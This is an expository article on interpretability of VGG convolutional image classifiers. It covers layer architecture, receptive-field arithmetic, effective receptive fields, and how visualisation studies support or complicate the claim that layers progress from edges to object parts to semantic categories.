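# From edges to object parts to semantic concepts in the layers of VGG image classifiers

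## The VGG networks and the claim about their layers

VGG networks are convolutional neural networks that sort photographs into categories. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced them, and they are named after the Visual Geometry Group at the University of Oxford, where they were developed. Simonyan and Zisserman trained them on a version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Their team came first in localisation (drawing a box around the object) and second in classification in the 2014 ImageNet competition.

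According to a common account, the first layers of such a network detect edges, the middle layers detect textures and parts of objects, and the last layers represent whole objects and their categories. Nobody programmed these stages in, and the only labels in training were category names, so if the stages exist, training produced them.

### One image through VGG-16

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. During training, its input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The only preparation is to subtract the average colour of the training set from every pixel.

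A convolutional layer is a set of filters. Each filter in VGG-16 has a 3 × 3 square of weights for every channel of its input. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath them, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. For example, a filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right picks out vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. The products sum to 3 on a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, 0 on a patch of uniform brightness, and −3 on a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right.

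The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, f(z) = max(0, z), then replaces every negative number with zero, so the bright-to-dark edge now also gives 0. Without a non-linear step between layers, any number of them would reduce to a single linear layer.

Sliding the filter across the image one pixel at a time gives a grid of responses called a feature map. A border of zeros keeps the map the same size as the input. The first layer, conv1_1, has 64 filters, so it turns three colour grids into 64 feature maps. One filter, applied at every position, makes up one channel of the layer, also called a *unit*. Each filter in the second layer extends across all 64 maps, so a single unit can combine, for example, an edge response with a colour response beside it.

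Max-pooling then divides each map into 2 × 2 squares and keeps only the largest number in each. This halves the map's width and height and loses some information about exactly where a response occurred. A block is a run of convolutional layers that ends in a pooling layer. VGG-16 has five blocks, and conv4_2, for example, is the second convolutional layer of block 4.

| Block | Convolutional layers | Channels | Map size | Map size after pooling |
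|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | conv1_1, conv1_2 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 112 × 112 |
| 2 | conv2_1, conv2_2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 56 × 56 |
| 3 | conv3_1 to conv3_3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 28 × 28 |
| 4 | conv4_1 to conv4_3 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 14 × 14 |
| 5 | conv5_1 to conv5_3 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 7 × 7 |

Block 5 outputs 512 maps of 7 × 7, or 25,088 numbers. These go into three fully connected layers, where every output has a weight for every input, so the outputs are no longer arranged by position in the image. The first two layers, usually called fc6 and fc7, have 4,096 outputs each. The third, fc8, has 1,000, one for each class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. Of the network's 138 million weights, about 103 million are in fc6.

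The map sizes in the table hold only for a 224 × 224 input. *Use Of Convolutional Neural Networks In Detection Of Branch Dieback Disease* (2026), which adapts VGG-16 to tell healthy from diseased pequi trees, shrinks its images to 64 × 64. The last map is then 2 × 2, and a block 5 unit covers a far larger share of the picture than in Oxford's version. Layer numbers can also be ambiguous, which block names such as conv2_2 avoid. *A Single Image Is All You Need* (2025), a method for finding defects in images, takes its features from the "eighth layer" of VGG-19 and gives their size as 128 maps of 112 × 112. The eighth convolutional layer of VGG-19 is conv3_4, which has 256 maps of 56 × 56. The stated size fits conv2_2, which is eighth if every ReLU and pooling step also counts as a layer.

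### Six configurations and the case for small filters

Simonyan and Zisserman compared six networks, including VGG-16, to test whether depth improves accuracy. They added layers and kept the rest of the design nearly constant. The error in the table is the share of validation images for which the top-scoring class was wrong. The shorter side of every image was scaled to 256 pixels in both training and testing.

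| Configuration | Weight layers | Difference from the one before | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | – | 133 | 29.6 |
| A-LRN | 11 | adds a normalisation step | 133 | 29.7 |
| B | 13 | drops that step; two more 3 × 3 layers | 133 | 28.7 |
| C | 16 | three more layers, with 1 × 1 filters | 134 | 28.1 |
| D (VGG-16) | 16 | those three layers use 3 × 3 filters | 138 | 27.0 |
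| E (VGG-19) | 19 | three more 3 × 3 layers | 144 | 27.3 |

Adding layers helped up to a point, but VGG-19 did slightly worse than VGG-16 in this comparison. When the researchers varied the scale of the training images between 256 and 512 pixels, the two were almost level, at 25.6% for VGG-16 and 25.5% for VGG-19.

Earlier networks had used large filters in their first layer, such as the 11 × 11 filters in AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the 2012 competition. Simonyan and Zisserman used 3 × 3 filters throughout, the smallest size that covers a central position and its neighbours on every side. Each response depends on a 5 × 5 patch after two stacked 3 × 3 layers, and on a 7 × 7 patch after three. If every layer has C input channels and C output channels, three 3 × 3 layers need 3 × (3² × C²) = 27C² weights, while a single 7 × 7 layer needs 7² × C² = 49C², which is 81% more. The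 three-layer stack also applies ReLU three times instead of once, so it can make more complicated distinctions.

They tested the argument by replacing each pair of 3 × 3 layers in configuration B with one 5 × 5 layer. The shallower network's top-1 error was 7% higher than B's. Configuration D also outperformed C, which is equally deep. This supports the view that extra non-linear steps help, but filters that take in neighbouring positions help more.

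These reasons concern accuracy and the number of weights, so they give no grounds for expecting edges in one layer and dog faces in another. The training is more relevant to that question, because the network received only random 224 × 224 crops of photographs. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that a crop from a much enlarged photograph may contain just part of an object, but the crop still carried the label of the whole object. Training therefore directly rewarded recognising things from their parts.

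### The hierarchy claim, and four claims inside it

Probably the best-known version of the account of edges, parts and objects is in LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's (2015) review of deep learning for *Nature*. They wrote that the first layer typically represents edges at particular orientations and places, and the second detects motifs, or arrangements of edges. The third "may assemble motifs into larger combinations that correspond to parts of familiar objects", and later layers "would detect objects as combinations of these parts".

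That passage is hedged with "typically", "may" and "would", but Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) leave out the "may" and the "would" when they quote it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They quote it as a statement of the view they dispute, that these networks recognise objects by their shapes. The passage's layer numbering also doesn't transfer to VGG. VGG-16's third convolutional layer is conv2_1, where each response depends on a patch ten pixels wide, too small to hold a recognisable part of most photographed objects. For VGG, "first, second, third" has to mean something like early, middle and late.

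LeCun and colleagues also say that images themselves have this same hierarchy, in which edges form motifs, motifs form parts, and parts form objects, and that deep networks exploit it. But the presence of this structure in images does not establish that networks use it, because a network can find the right label through some other regularity in a photograph.

Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks*, a review for vision scientists, described the same progression in terms of meaning, writing that the layers appear to "gradually transform a space-based visual to a shape-based and semantic representation". His examples came from AlexNet and from a 2014 network by Ken Chatfield and colleagues, including Simonyan and Zisserman, which isn't one of the six VGG configurations. He cautioned that the units in the pictures he reproduced, which were made with Zeiler and Fergus's visualisation method,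 had been selected because they looked interpretable, and that units like them "may be the exception rather than the rule".

The claim still appears in recent papers. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) wrote that they believe deep networks excel because features in one layer combine into more abstract features in the next. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) reports that images synthesised to excite single channels progress from edges and textures to objects, though its examples include ResNet50V2, MobileNet and a vision transformer, which have different architectures from VGG.

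For VGG the account contains at least four claims, and they can fail separately.

1. *Ordering*: simple features come in earlier layers than complex ones.
2. *Composition*: the network builds later features out of the earlier ones, as a car out of wheels and windows.
3. *Category*: the last layers represent kinds of things.
4. *Transition*: the change from visual to semantic happens at an identifiable depth.

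The architecture guarantees some of this ordering, so it is easy to overrate the evidence for it. A unit in block 1 depends on only a handful of pixels, so it could not respond to a whole dog however the network was trained. The ordering could fail only in later blocks. Complexity might stop rising in the middle blocks, or simple features might persist to the end.

The claim that later layers build on earlier features is trivially true in a weak sense, because VGG computes every number in conv5_1 only from the output of block 4. The stronger claim is that a unit for cars gets its main support from units for car parts. A gallery with one picture per unit cannot test this, because it would look the same if the network had wheel units in block 4 and car units in block 5 with hardly any connection between them. Evidence for the stronger claim has to come from the weights between layers or from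 interventions on the earlier units.

Similarly, fc8 represents categories because Simonyan and Zisserman gave it one output per class and trained those outputs to match the labels. The category claim needs to be about fc7, fc6 and block 5, where nobody prescribed what the units should respond to. The two reviews don't clearly agree on the transition claim. LeCun and colleagues assign stages to numbered layers, while Kriegeskorte wrote that the transition happens "gradually". If he is right, which layer counts as the first semantic one depends on how much semantic content one requires.

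### Three tests of "semantic"

Whether the claim holds also depends on what "semantic" means. Roughly, a semantic representation is organised by what things are rather than how they look, and researchers have measured this in several different ways.

One test is to match single units to named concepts. The experimenter collects the images, or regions of images, that a unit responds to most strongly and asks whether a single word covers them. A unit is a *detector* if it responds strongly to one kind of content, across its variations, and weakly to everything else. A unit that responds strongly to both dogs and car wheels is therefore not a dog detector. Kriegeskorte mentions AlexNet units that appear selective for faces and for printed text, although neither was a training category, but he also warns that such names can make a unit seem more categorical than it is. *Can machine learning for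 quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) argues that in a trained convolutional network, typically no single filter corresponds to one human concept, because the evidence is spread over many channels. Such a network would fail this test no matter how much it had learned about categories.

The linear test avoids the difficulty by using a whole layer at once. If x is the list of a layer's responses to one image, the category "dog" is linearly readable from the layer when some weights w and threshold b make the weighted sum w·x exceed b for dogs and fall below it for everything else. LeCun and colleagues describe the hidden layers as distorting the input until the categories become separable in this way. Simonyan and Zisserman ran a version of the test in their original paper. They removed fc8, froze the rest of the network, and trained linear classifiers on fc7's 4,096 responses to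 images from other, smaller collections. The results matched or beat those of more elaborate systems. This is good evidence that fc7 holds category information in a linearly readable form, and that the information is useful beyond the original 1,000 classes. It doesn't show whether any single unit stands for a category, or how much of the same information was already readable in block 4.

The last test is invariance, which means that the response should persist when appearance changes but the category does not. LeCun and colleagues use the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may look nearly identical. A semantic representation groups the two Samoyeds and separates them from the wolf. Changes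 in pose, lighting or surface test invariance better than small shifts in position, because max-pooling gives the network some tolerance to small shifts whatever its filters have learned.

These tests can give different results for the same unit. For example, a unit that responds to long white fur might look like a Samoyed detector on ordinary photographs, and it would be useful in a linear classifier. But it would not respond to a Samoyed whose fur had been shorn.

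### Why VGG, and what people use it for now

The hierarchy claim is not specific to VGG. The VGG networks became a standard object of study largely because they were convenient. Simonyan and Zisserman released the trained weights of VGG-16 and VGG-19, so other groups could skip two to three weeks of training on four graphics processors and examine exactly the same units. The design is also very simple for a deep network, with a single sequence of layers and one filter size throughout. GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 classification contest, had a more complex topology and mixed three filter sizes. In ResNet, which Bengio and colleagues called the most popular convolutional family by 2021, shortcuts carry information past some of the layers. Each VGG layer takes only the previous layer's output as input, so it makes sense to ask what one layer adds.

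VGG is long out of date as a classifier, though it still appears in applied work like the pequi tree study. Its more distinctive use in 2025 and 2026 is in training systems that sharpen or generate images, where it measures how far the output is from the target. Comparing pixels works badly for this, since a texture shifted by one pixel counts as a large error. A *perceptual loss* instead passes both images through a frozen VGG network and compares their feature maps. *Perceptually Regularized Diffusion Model for Image Super-Resolution* (2026) uses VGG-19 this way. *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) includes the standard VGG-16 version of LPIPS, a 2018 similarity measure, among its baselines, alongside losses built on the newer image models DINOv2 and SigLIP 2.

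Users of VGG tend to assume the hierarchy claim is true. *A compressed code for memory discrimination* (2025) takes what it calls perceptual and semantic features of its pictures from layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, so its conclusions about meaning in memory depend on those labels being right. Users also disagree about what the layers contain. The super-resolution paper says VGG encodes both low-level detail and high-level semantic information. *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026), which fills gaps in satellite temperature maps, found that VGG-19 worked better than ResNet-50 as a loss network. It gives nearly the opposite description of VGG, saying that VGG-19's features are biased toward texture and that ResNet-50 is the network suited to semantic abstraction. The better temperature maps are a reason to use VGG-19 for that task, but they can't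 show which description of its layers is correct.

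## How much of the image each layer can see

The *receptive field* of a unit is the square of input pixels that can affect one of its responses, so it limits what the unit can detect. The field's size depends only on the network's design, so it can be calculated before training.

### From 3 pixels to 212

A response in conv1_1 depends on a 3 × 3 patch of pixels. A response in conv1_2 depends on a 3 × 3 patch of conv1_1 responses, and their overlapping squares together cover 5 × 5 pixels. To continue this through the network, two numbers are needed at each layer. One is the width of the receptive field, r. The other is the spacing, j, which is the distance in input pixels between neighbouring responses. At the input, both are 1. A layer with a window k wide (its kernel size) that moves s steps at a time (its stride) changes them as follows:

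r_new = r + (k − 1) × j

j_new = j × s

A window k responses wide widens the field by (k − 1)j pixels, where j is the spacing in pixels between neighbouring responses in the layer's input. Every convolutional layer in VGG-16 has k = 3 and stride s = 1, so it widens the field by 2j and leaves the spacing unchanged. Every pooling layer has k = 2 and s = 2, so it widens the field by j and doubles the spacing. A 3 × 3 filter therefore adds 2 pixels in block 1, where j = 1, and 32 pixels in block 5, where j = 16.

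| Layer | k | s | Calculation | Receptive field (pixels) | Spacing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2 × 1 | 3 | 1 |
| conv1_2 | 3 | 1 | 3 + 2 × 1 | 5 | 1 |
| pool1 | 2 | 2 | 5 + 1 × 1 | 6 | 2 |
| conv2_1 | 3 | 1 | 6 + 2 × 2 | 10 | 2 |
| conv2_2 | 3 | 1 | 10 + 2 × 2 | 14 | 2 |
| pool2 | 2 | 2 | 14 + 1 × 2 | 16 | 4 |
| conv3_1 | 3 | 1 | 16 + 2 × 4 | 24 | 4 |
| conv3_2 | 3 | 1 | 24 + 2 × 4 | 32 | 4 |
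| conv3_3 | 3 | 1 | 32 + 2 × 4 | 40 | 4 |
| pool3 | 2 | 2 | 40 + 1 × 4 | 44 | 8 |
| conv4_1 | 3 | 1 | 44 + 2 × 8 | 60 | 8 |
| conv4_2 | 3 | 1 | 60 + 2 × 8 | 76 | 8 |
| conv4_3 | 3 | 1 | 76 + 2 × 8 | 92 | 8 |
| pool4 | 2 | 2 | 92 + 1 × 8 | 100 | 16 |
| conv5_1 | 3 | 1 | 100 + 2 × 16 | 132 | 16 |
| conv5_2 | 3 | 1 | 132 + 2 × 16 | 164 | 16 |
| conv5_3 | 3 | 1 | 164 + 2 × 16 | 196 | 16 |
| pool5 | 2 | 2 | 196 + 1 × 16 | 212 | 32 |
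| fc6 | 7 | 1 | 212 + 6 × 32 | 404 | 32 |

*Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) lists the same sizes up to pool5. Block 5 adds more than half of the 212-pixel width of the pool5 field. VGG-19 has one extra 3 × 3 layer in each of blocks 3, 4 and 5. These layers add 8, 16 and 32 pixels, so its pool5 field is 268 pixels wide.

The 404-pixel receptive field of fc6 is wider than the 224-pixel image because fields near the border extend into the zeros that each layer adds around its input, as Araujo, Norris and Sim explain in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). In VGG-16 this margin reaches 90 pixels on each side by pool5, and 224 + 90 + 90 = 404. The margin also makes the 49 positions in pool5 cover different amounts of the image. The field of the central position covers 212 × 212 real pixels, nearly the whole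 image, but the field of a corner position contains only 122 × 122, about 30% of the image. With larger inputs, more of the 404-pixel field can fall on real pixels. Simonyan and Zisserman tested their networks on such inputs by sliding fc6 across the last feature maps as a 7 × 7 filter.

### What fits in the square

A 3-pixel square can hold little more than an edge or a change of colour. At conv3_3, the 40-pixel field spans 18% of the width of a 224-pixel image. If a dog's head is 90 pixels wide, this field can cover an eye and some of the fur around it. The 92-pixel field at conv4_3 can cover the whole head, and the 196-pixel field at conv5_3 can cover the head and much of the body.

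However, no layer's receptive field is the right size for heads in general, because each field has a fixed size in pixels, while the size of a head varies between images. Simonyan and Zisserman trained at scales from 256 to 512 pixels, so a head 90 pixels wide at the smallest scale would be 180 pixels wide at the largest, too big to fit in the receptive field of any layer before block 5. A distant dog could fit whole into 40 pixels.

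Yu and colleagues compared image patches that produce similar responses at two of these layers, using the released VGG-16 and ImageNet photographs. They cut patches the size of each layer's receptive field and arranged them on a plane so that patches with similar responses lay close together. At conv4_1, where patches are 60 pixels wide, neighbouring patches shared a texture or a simple shape, such as slanted lines, animal fur or water. At conv5_3, where patches are 196 pixels wide, the three regions they enlarged contained cars, insects and dog faces.

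This fits the hierarchy claim, but the two layers differed in patch size as well as depth. A 60-pixel patch from a close-up of a car could show only paintwork or part of a wheel, whatever conv4_1 had learned. Small faces and distant cars do fit into 60 pixels, though, so patch size doesn't fully explain the result.

### The pixels that count most

A unit's receptive field includes every pixel that has any effect on its response, however small. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that this effect is concentrated near the centre of the field. They measured a pixel's effect by how much the response changes when the pixel changes slightly, and called the region with a non-negligible effect the *effective receptive field*.

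Pixels in the centre matter more because more routes lead from them to the response. With three stacked layers of 3 × 3 filters, the number of routes from each pixel along one row of the 7-pixel-wide field is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 7 × 7 = 49 routes and each corner pixel has one. If every weight is 1 and there is no ReLU, a pixel's effect equals its number of routes.

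With more layers, this profile approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve. Its standard deviation after n layers is √(n(k² − 1)/12), which for 3 × 3 filters is √(2n/3). Six layers give a standard deviation of 2 pixels inside a 13-pixel field, and 24 layers give 4 pixels inside a 49-pixel field. The effective field takes up a shrinking share of the full field because it grows with the square root of depth, while the full field grows in proportion to depth.

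Luo and colleagues extended the result to random weights and, with some simplifying assumptions, to ReLU. In artificial networks with 3 × 3 filters, the effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. The formula assumes a stride of one throughout, so it doesn't apply directly to VGG, which downsamples between blocks. Luo and colleagues found that downsampling enlarges the effective field considerably. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) reports that ResNets trained on ImageNet also departed from the square-root rule, with the effective field no longer growing beyond a certain depth.

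Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) measured the effective field at each layer of VGG-16 from conv2_1 to conv5_3 in *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector*, a study of an object detector built on that network. They slid a small patch over each of 300 images and recorded how much each unit's responses changed at each position. They centred the map of these changes on the point of greatest change and counted the pixels where the change was at least average for the region. The square root of that count, averaged over units, gave the field's width.

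| Layer | Receptive field (pixels) | Measured effective field (pixels) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2_2 | 14 | 9.8 | 0.70 |
| conv3_3 | 40 | 25.4 | 0.64 |
| conv4_3 | 92 | 54.1 | 0.59 |
| conv5_1 | 132 | 77.6 | 0.59 |
| conv5_3 | 196 | 104.2 | 0.53 |

The absolute widths depend heavily on the threshold. Some pixels must fall below the average unless they all have the same effect, so this method nearly always gives a width smaller than the full field. If half the pixels were above average, the ratio would be √0.5 (about 0.71), which is roughly what Xiang and colleagues found in block 2. The fall to 0.53 at conv5_3 is more informative, because it means that only about 28% of the area has an above-average effect there. The effect is therefore more concentrated in the deeper layers, as the theory predicts.

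An earlier measurement supports this. *ParseNet* (Liu, Rabinovich and Berg, 2015) adapted VGG-16 to label every pixel of an image and measured its effective field by sliding a patch of random noise across the input. The last layer had a theoretical field of 404 pixels, but its effective field barely covered a quarter of the image.

A region 104 pixels wide spans a little under half the width of a 224-pixel image. In a close-up of a dog, it could contain the head but not the whole animal. So even in the last convolutional layer, a typical unit responds mainly to a region the size of a large part or a small object, although pixels outside that region still have some influence.

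### Whether growing fields produce the hierarchy

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) observed that in deeper layers of networks similar to AlexNet, receptive fields grow and the image regions that activate units become more meaningful. VGG is usually described as showing both trends too. The first trend could explain the second, though their occurring together does not prove it. Edges fit into small fields, parts need larger ones and whole objects need the largest, so a network whose fields grow with depth might be expected to detect edges, then parts, then objects.

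The size of a unit's receptive field limits how large a pattern it can detect, so block 1 can't contain detectors for whole objects. But a unit with a large field doesn't have to detect something large.

A conv5_3 unit could have a nominal field of 196 pixels and still be an edge detector, and it's easy to build one by hand. A 3 × 3 filter with a weight of 1 in the centre of one channel and 0 everywhere else copies the unit below it. ReLU leaves the copy unchanged, because the responses it receives are already zero or positive. A chain of such filters could carry an edge response from conv1_1 to conv5_3. Pooling would blur its position, so the final response would be the strongest edge response in an 18 × 18 patch. Whether VGG-16 has many units like this depends on its training.

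An untrained VGG-16 has the same receptive fields as those in the table above. Its weights are random and contain no information about dogs or cars, so there is no reason to expect a unit that responds to dogs in many poses and to little else. This is an inference from the network's design rather than an experimental result, but if it is right, large receptive fields alone can't produce object detectors.

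Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture but different training. One had learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, and the other to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms and streets, from a collection called Places. The full field in the last pooling layer was 195 pixels wide in both, and the measured effective fields were nearly the same, at 70 and 72 pixels. Yet when people labelled what the units responded to, the scene network had more units for whole objects, and the ImageNet network had more for object parts and for simple elements and colours, a difference that field size can't explain.

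Effective fields also depend partly on training. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label street scenes and found that the effective field in its top convolutional layer grew from about 100 to almost 150 pixels across, while the theoretical field stayed at 505. The effective field also grew in a second ResNet, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. If VGG behaves similarly, some of the growth in its effective fields could be a result of learning to use larger patterns rather than its cause.

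### Context and depth in the VGG configurations

Receptive fields could still matter for accuracy, even if they don't determine what units detect. Araujo and colleagues found that across well-known networks, ImageNet accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of receptive field size. They conjectured that a large field is necessary but not sufficient for recognition, and noted that the networks also differ in depth, width and other features. Simonyan and Zisserman's configurations allow a more controlled comparison because they share most of their design.

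C and D differ only in three layers, which have 1 × 1 filters in C and 3 × 3 filters in D. With k = 1, the rule above gives (1 − 1) × j = 0, so C's three layers add a non-linear step without widening the field. C therefore has the same 156-pixel field at pool5 as the 13-layer configuration B, while D's field is 212 pixels. The last three columns give the top-1 error (%) for different sizes of training image, measured along the shorter side.

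| Configuration | Weight layers | pool5 field (pixels) | 256 pixels | 384 pixels | 256 to 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 13 | 156 | 28.7 | – | – |
| C | 16 | 156 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 27.3 |
| D (VGG-16) | 16 | 212 | 27.0 | 26.8 | 25.6 |
| E (VGG-19) | 19 | 268 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 25.5 |

C is deeper than B but has the same receptive field, and its error is 0.6 points lower. D is as deep as C but has a wider field, and its error is another 1.1 points lower. D also has a lower error than C at the other two training settings, by 1.3 and 1.7 points, so the benefit of the wider filters doesn't depend on one image scale.

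A 3 × 3 filter has nine times as many weights as a 1 × 1 filter, so some of D's advantage could come from its extra weights instead of the extra context. The shallow network with 5 × 5 filters is some evidence against this. It had the same receptive field as B and, assuming it kept B's channel counts, more convolutional weights (about 10.9 million to B's 9.4 million), but it did worse. So extra weights did not make up for the lost depth there, though they may still have helped D.

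In both C and D, fc6 covers the whole image. The networks differ in how much surrounding context their convolutional layers can combine before that point. The comparison measures only accuracy, so it can't show that D used the extra context to build detectors for parts or objects.

Larger receptive fields seem to stop helping once they are about as large as the image. VGG-19's pool5 field is wider than a 224-pixel training crop, and VGG-19 does no better overall than VGG-16. With smaller images, this happens much earlier in the network. *Size Matters* (2021) reports that in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10's 32-pixel-wide images, the eighth convolutional layer already supported the same accuracy as the full network. That layer, conv4_1, has a receptive field of 60 pixels.

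## Visual primitives: edges, colours, curves and textures

Researchers have to examine a unit's responses to learn what it detects, because its receptive field only limits what it could detect. In the early and middle layers, they mostly report *visual primitives*, which are local image properties that can be described without naming an object category. These are usually edges, colours, curves and textures.

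### What separates the detectors

One image that strongly activates a unit isn't enough to show what the unit detects. Suppose a unit responds strongly to a patch of black and white stripes. It could be an edge detector that happens to line up with one of the stripes, or a texture detector that would respond wherever the stripes fell. To tell which, an experimenter has to alter the patch and see which changes leave the response the same.

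| Detector | Responds to | Changes with little effect | Changes with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | a boundary between light and dark, or between two colours | overall brightness | orientation, position |
| Colour | a particular hue | the arrangement of shapes | hue |
| Curve | an arc facing one way | colour, brightness, surface texture | orientation |
| Texture | a pattern that fills the field | position of the pattern | scale of the pattern |

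A *texture* is an image region whose statistics are the same at every position. For example, any large enough crop of gravel has a similar mix of light and dark spots at a similar spacing, although no two crops match pixel by pixel. A face isn't a texture, because a crop around the eye differs systematically from a crop around the chin.

The vertical-edge filter described earlier fits the first row of the table. Its weights add up to zero, so brightening every pixel by the same amount doesn't change its output, but doubling the contrast doubles it.

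The *phase* of a striped pattern is its position within the cycle of light and dark, measured from 0° to 360°. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, explain why phase matters by comparing two kinds of cell in the visual cortex of mammals. Simple and complex cells both prefer stripes of one orientation, but simple cells respond at only one phase, while complex cells respond at any phase.

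The standard model of a complex cell uses two striped filters offset by a quarter of a cycle. When the image contains stripes with phase θ, one filter gives A cos θ and the other gives A sin θ, where A depends on contrast. The cell adds the squares of these outputs, A² cos² θ + A² sin² θ = A², so its response doesn't depend on phase.

VGG has no squaring step, but it can approximate its effect. After ReLU, the responses of four units with preferred phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° sum to A(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which never falls below about 71% of its maximum. One convolutional layer could therefore combine four phase-specific units into a unit that barely depends on phase.

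The response of a phase-invariant unit at a single position in its feature map stays nearly constant while a pattern shifts inside the receptive field. This differs from the tolerance to position that every convolutional network has by design. Because each filter operates at every position, its response moves across the feature map when the pattern moves across the image.

### Three ways to picture a unit

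The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run thousands of photographs through the network and keep the patches that produce its strongest responses. The patches are real images, but they contain more than the pattern that activates the unit. If all of them show a dog on a lawn, the unit might be responding to the dog or the grass.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Zeiler and Fergus used a method called deconvolution to try to isolate the part of a photograph that causes a response. The method starts from one strong response to one photograph, sets every other response in that layer to zero, and works back towards the pixels by repeating three steps.

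1. *Unpooling*. On the way forward, the network records which position in each pooling window held the largest number. On the way back, the number returns to that position and the others get zero. If a 2 × 2 window held 1, 5, 0 and 2, pooling kept the 5, and unpooling puts it back in its original corner.
2. *Rectification*. ReLU removes negative numbers, as it does on the way forward.
3. *Filtering*. Each filter runs in reverse, spreading one number over the positions it came from in proportion to the filter's weights.

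The result looks like a fragment of the original photograph in which the parts that contributed most stand out. Some of this likeness comes from the recorded pooling positions, which are specific to the photograph. Zeiler and Fergus also point out that the method shows only one response at a time and misses what a layer's units do together.

*Activation maximisation* needs no photograph. It searches for the image x that maximises

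a(x) − βR(x),

where a(x) is the unit's response, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, the computer works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it.

The penalty, or regulariser, is necessary because an image can produce a strong response without being recognisable. For a filter in conv1_1, raising the contrast of a suitable patch raises the response without limit. If the overall contrast is fixed, the best patch is a copy of the filter. In deeper layers, an unpenalised search tends to produce noise-like patterns that people can't interpret. Researchers have penalised fine-grained noise and distance from real image patches, among other things, so the resulting picture depends partly on which penalty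 they choose.

### Zeiler and Fergus's account of five layers

Much of the familiar account of edges, textures and parts goes back to pictures that Zeiler and Fergus published of a modified AlexNet rather than VGG. Their network had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and was trained on ImageNet with 224 × 224 crops. They reduced AlexNet's first filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 because the original first layer contained mostly very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. They also moved the filters 2 pixels at a time instead of 4, because the larger steps had produced artefacts in the second layer.

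"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" took a random selection of units in layers 2 to 5 and found each unit's nine strongest responses to ImageNet's validation images. It shows each response as a deconvolved image beside the patch that produced it. The receptive field sizes below are calculated from the filter sizes of the paper's classifier, by the same rule as for VGG.

| Layer | Receptive field (pixels) | What Zeiler and Fergus reported | VGG-16 layer with the closest field |
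|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | corners, and edges combined with colours | conv3_1 (24) |
| 3 | 75 | textures such as mesh, and printed text | conv4_2 (76) |
| 4 | 107 | more class-specific patterns, such as dog faces and birds' legs | conv4_3 (92) |
| 5 | 139 | whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs | conv5_1 (132) |

Applying their layer numbers to VGG is misleading, as the last column shows. Their layer 2 has about the same receptive field size as VGG-16's fifth convolutional layer, and their layer 3 about the same as its ninth. This match is rough, because VGG applies many more non-linear steps before it reaches a given field size.

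The deconvolved pictures sometimes changed how a unit was interpreted. The patches for one layer 5 unit seemed to have little in common, but the pictures highlighted grass in the background of each. Layer 5 supposedly represents whole objects, yet this unit responded to something closer to a texture.

Zeiler and Fergus checked the method by sliding a grey square over three test photographs. The strongest layer 5 feature map responded much less when the square covered the region highlighted in its visualization. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, for example, the response fell when the square hid the dog's face. Three photographs are a small test, but they support the claim that the highlighted pixels drive the response. The test also showed that a unit's response and the network's classification can depend on different parts of a photograph. In one labelled "car wheel", the strongest layer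 5 map responded to writing on the car, while the probability of the correct class depended mainly on the wheel.

They also found that the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper layers took 40 to 50. This is consistent with later features building on earlier ones, but it doesn't show which earlier features each later unit uses.

### Deconvolution applied to VGG-16

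In *Visualizing and Comparing AlexNet and VGG using Deconvolutional Layers*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2016) applied the method to the released VGG-16 and compared that network with an AlexNet they had retrained on ImageNet without its normalisation layers. Both networks took 224 × 224 images. VGG-16 had a top-1 error of 29.5% and AlexNet 42.6% when tested on only the central crop of each validation image.

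They projected all of a layer's responses back to the pixels at once, instead of following single units. In their examples, the images from conv1_1 kept most of the photograph, and those from later layers gradually lost the background. By the last layer, only the parts most useful for classification remained. For a photograph of a mousetrap, this was the head of a mouse, presumably because mice and mousetraps often appear together in the training images. AlexNet's last convolutional layer kept more of the background than VGG-16's did.

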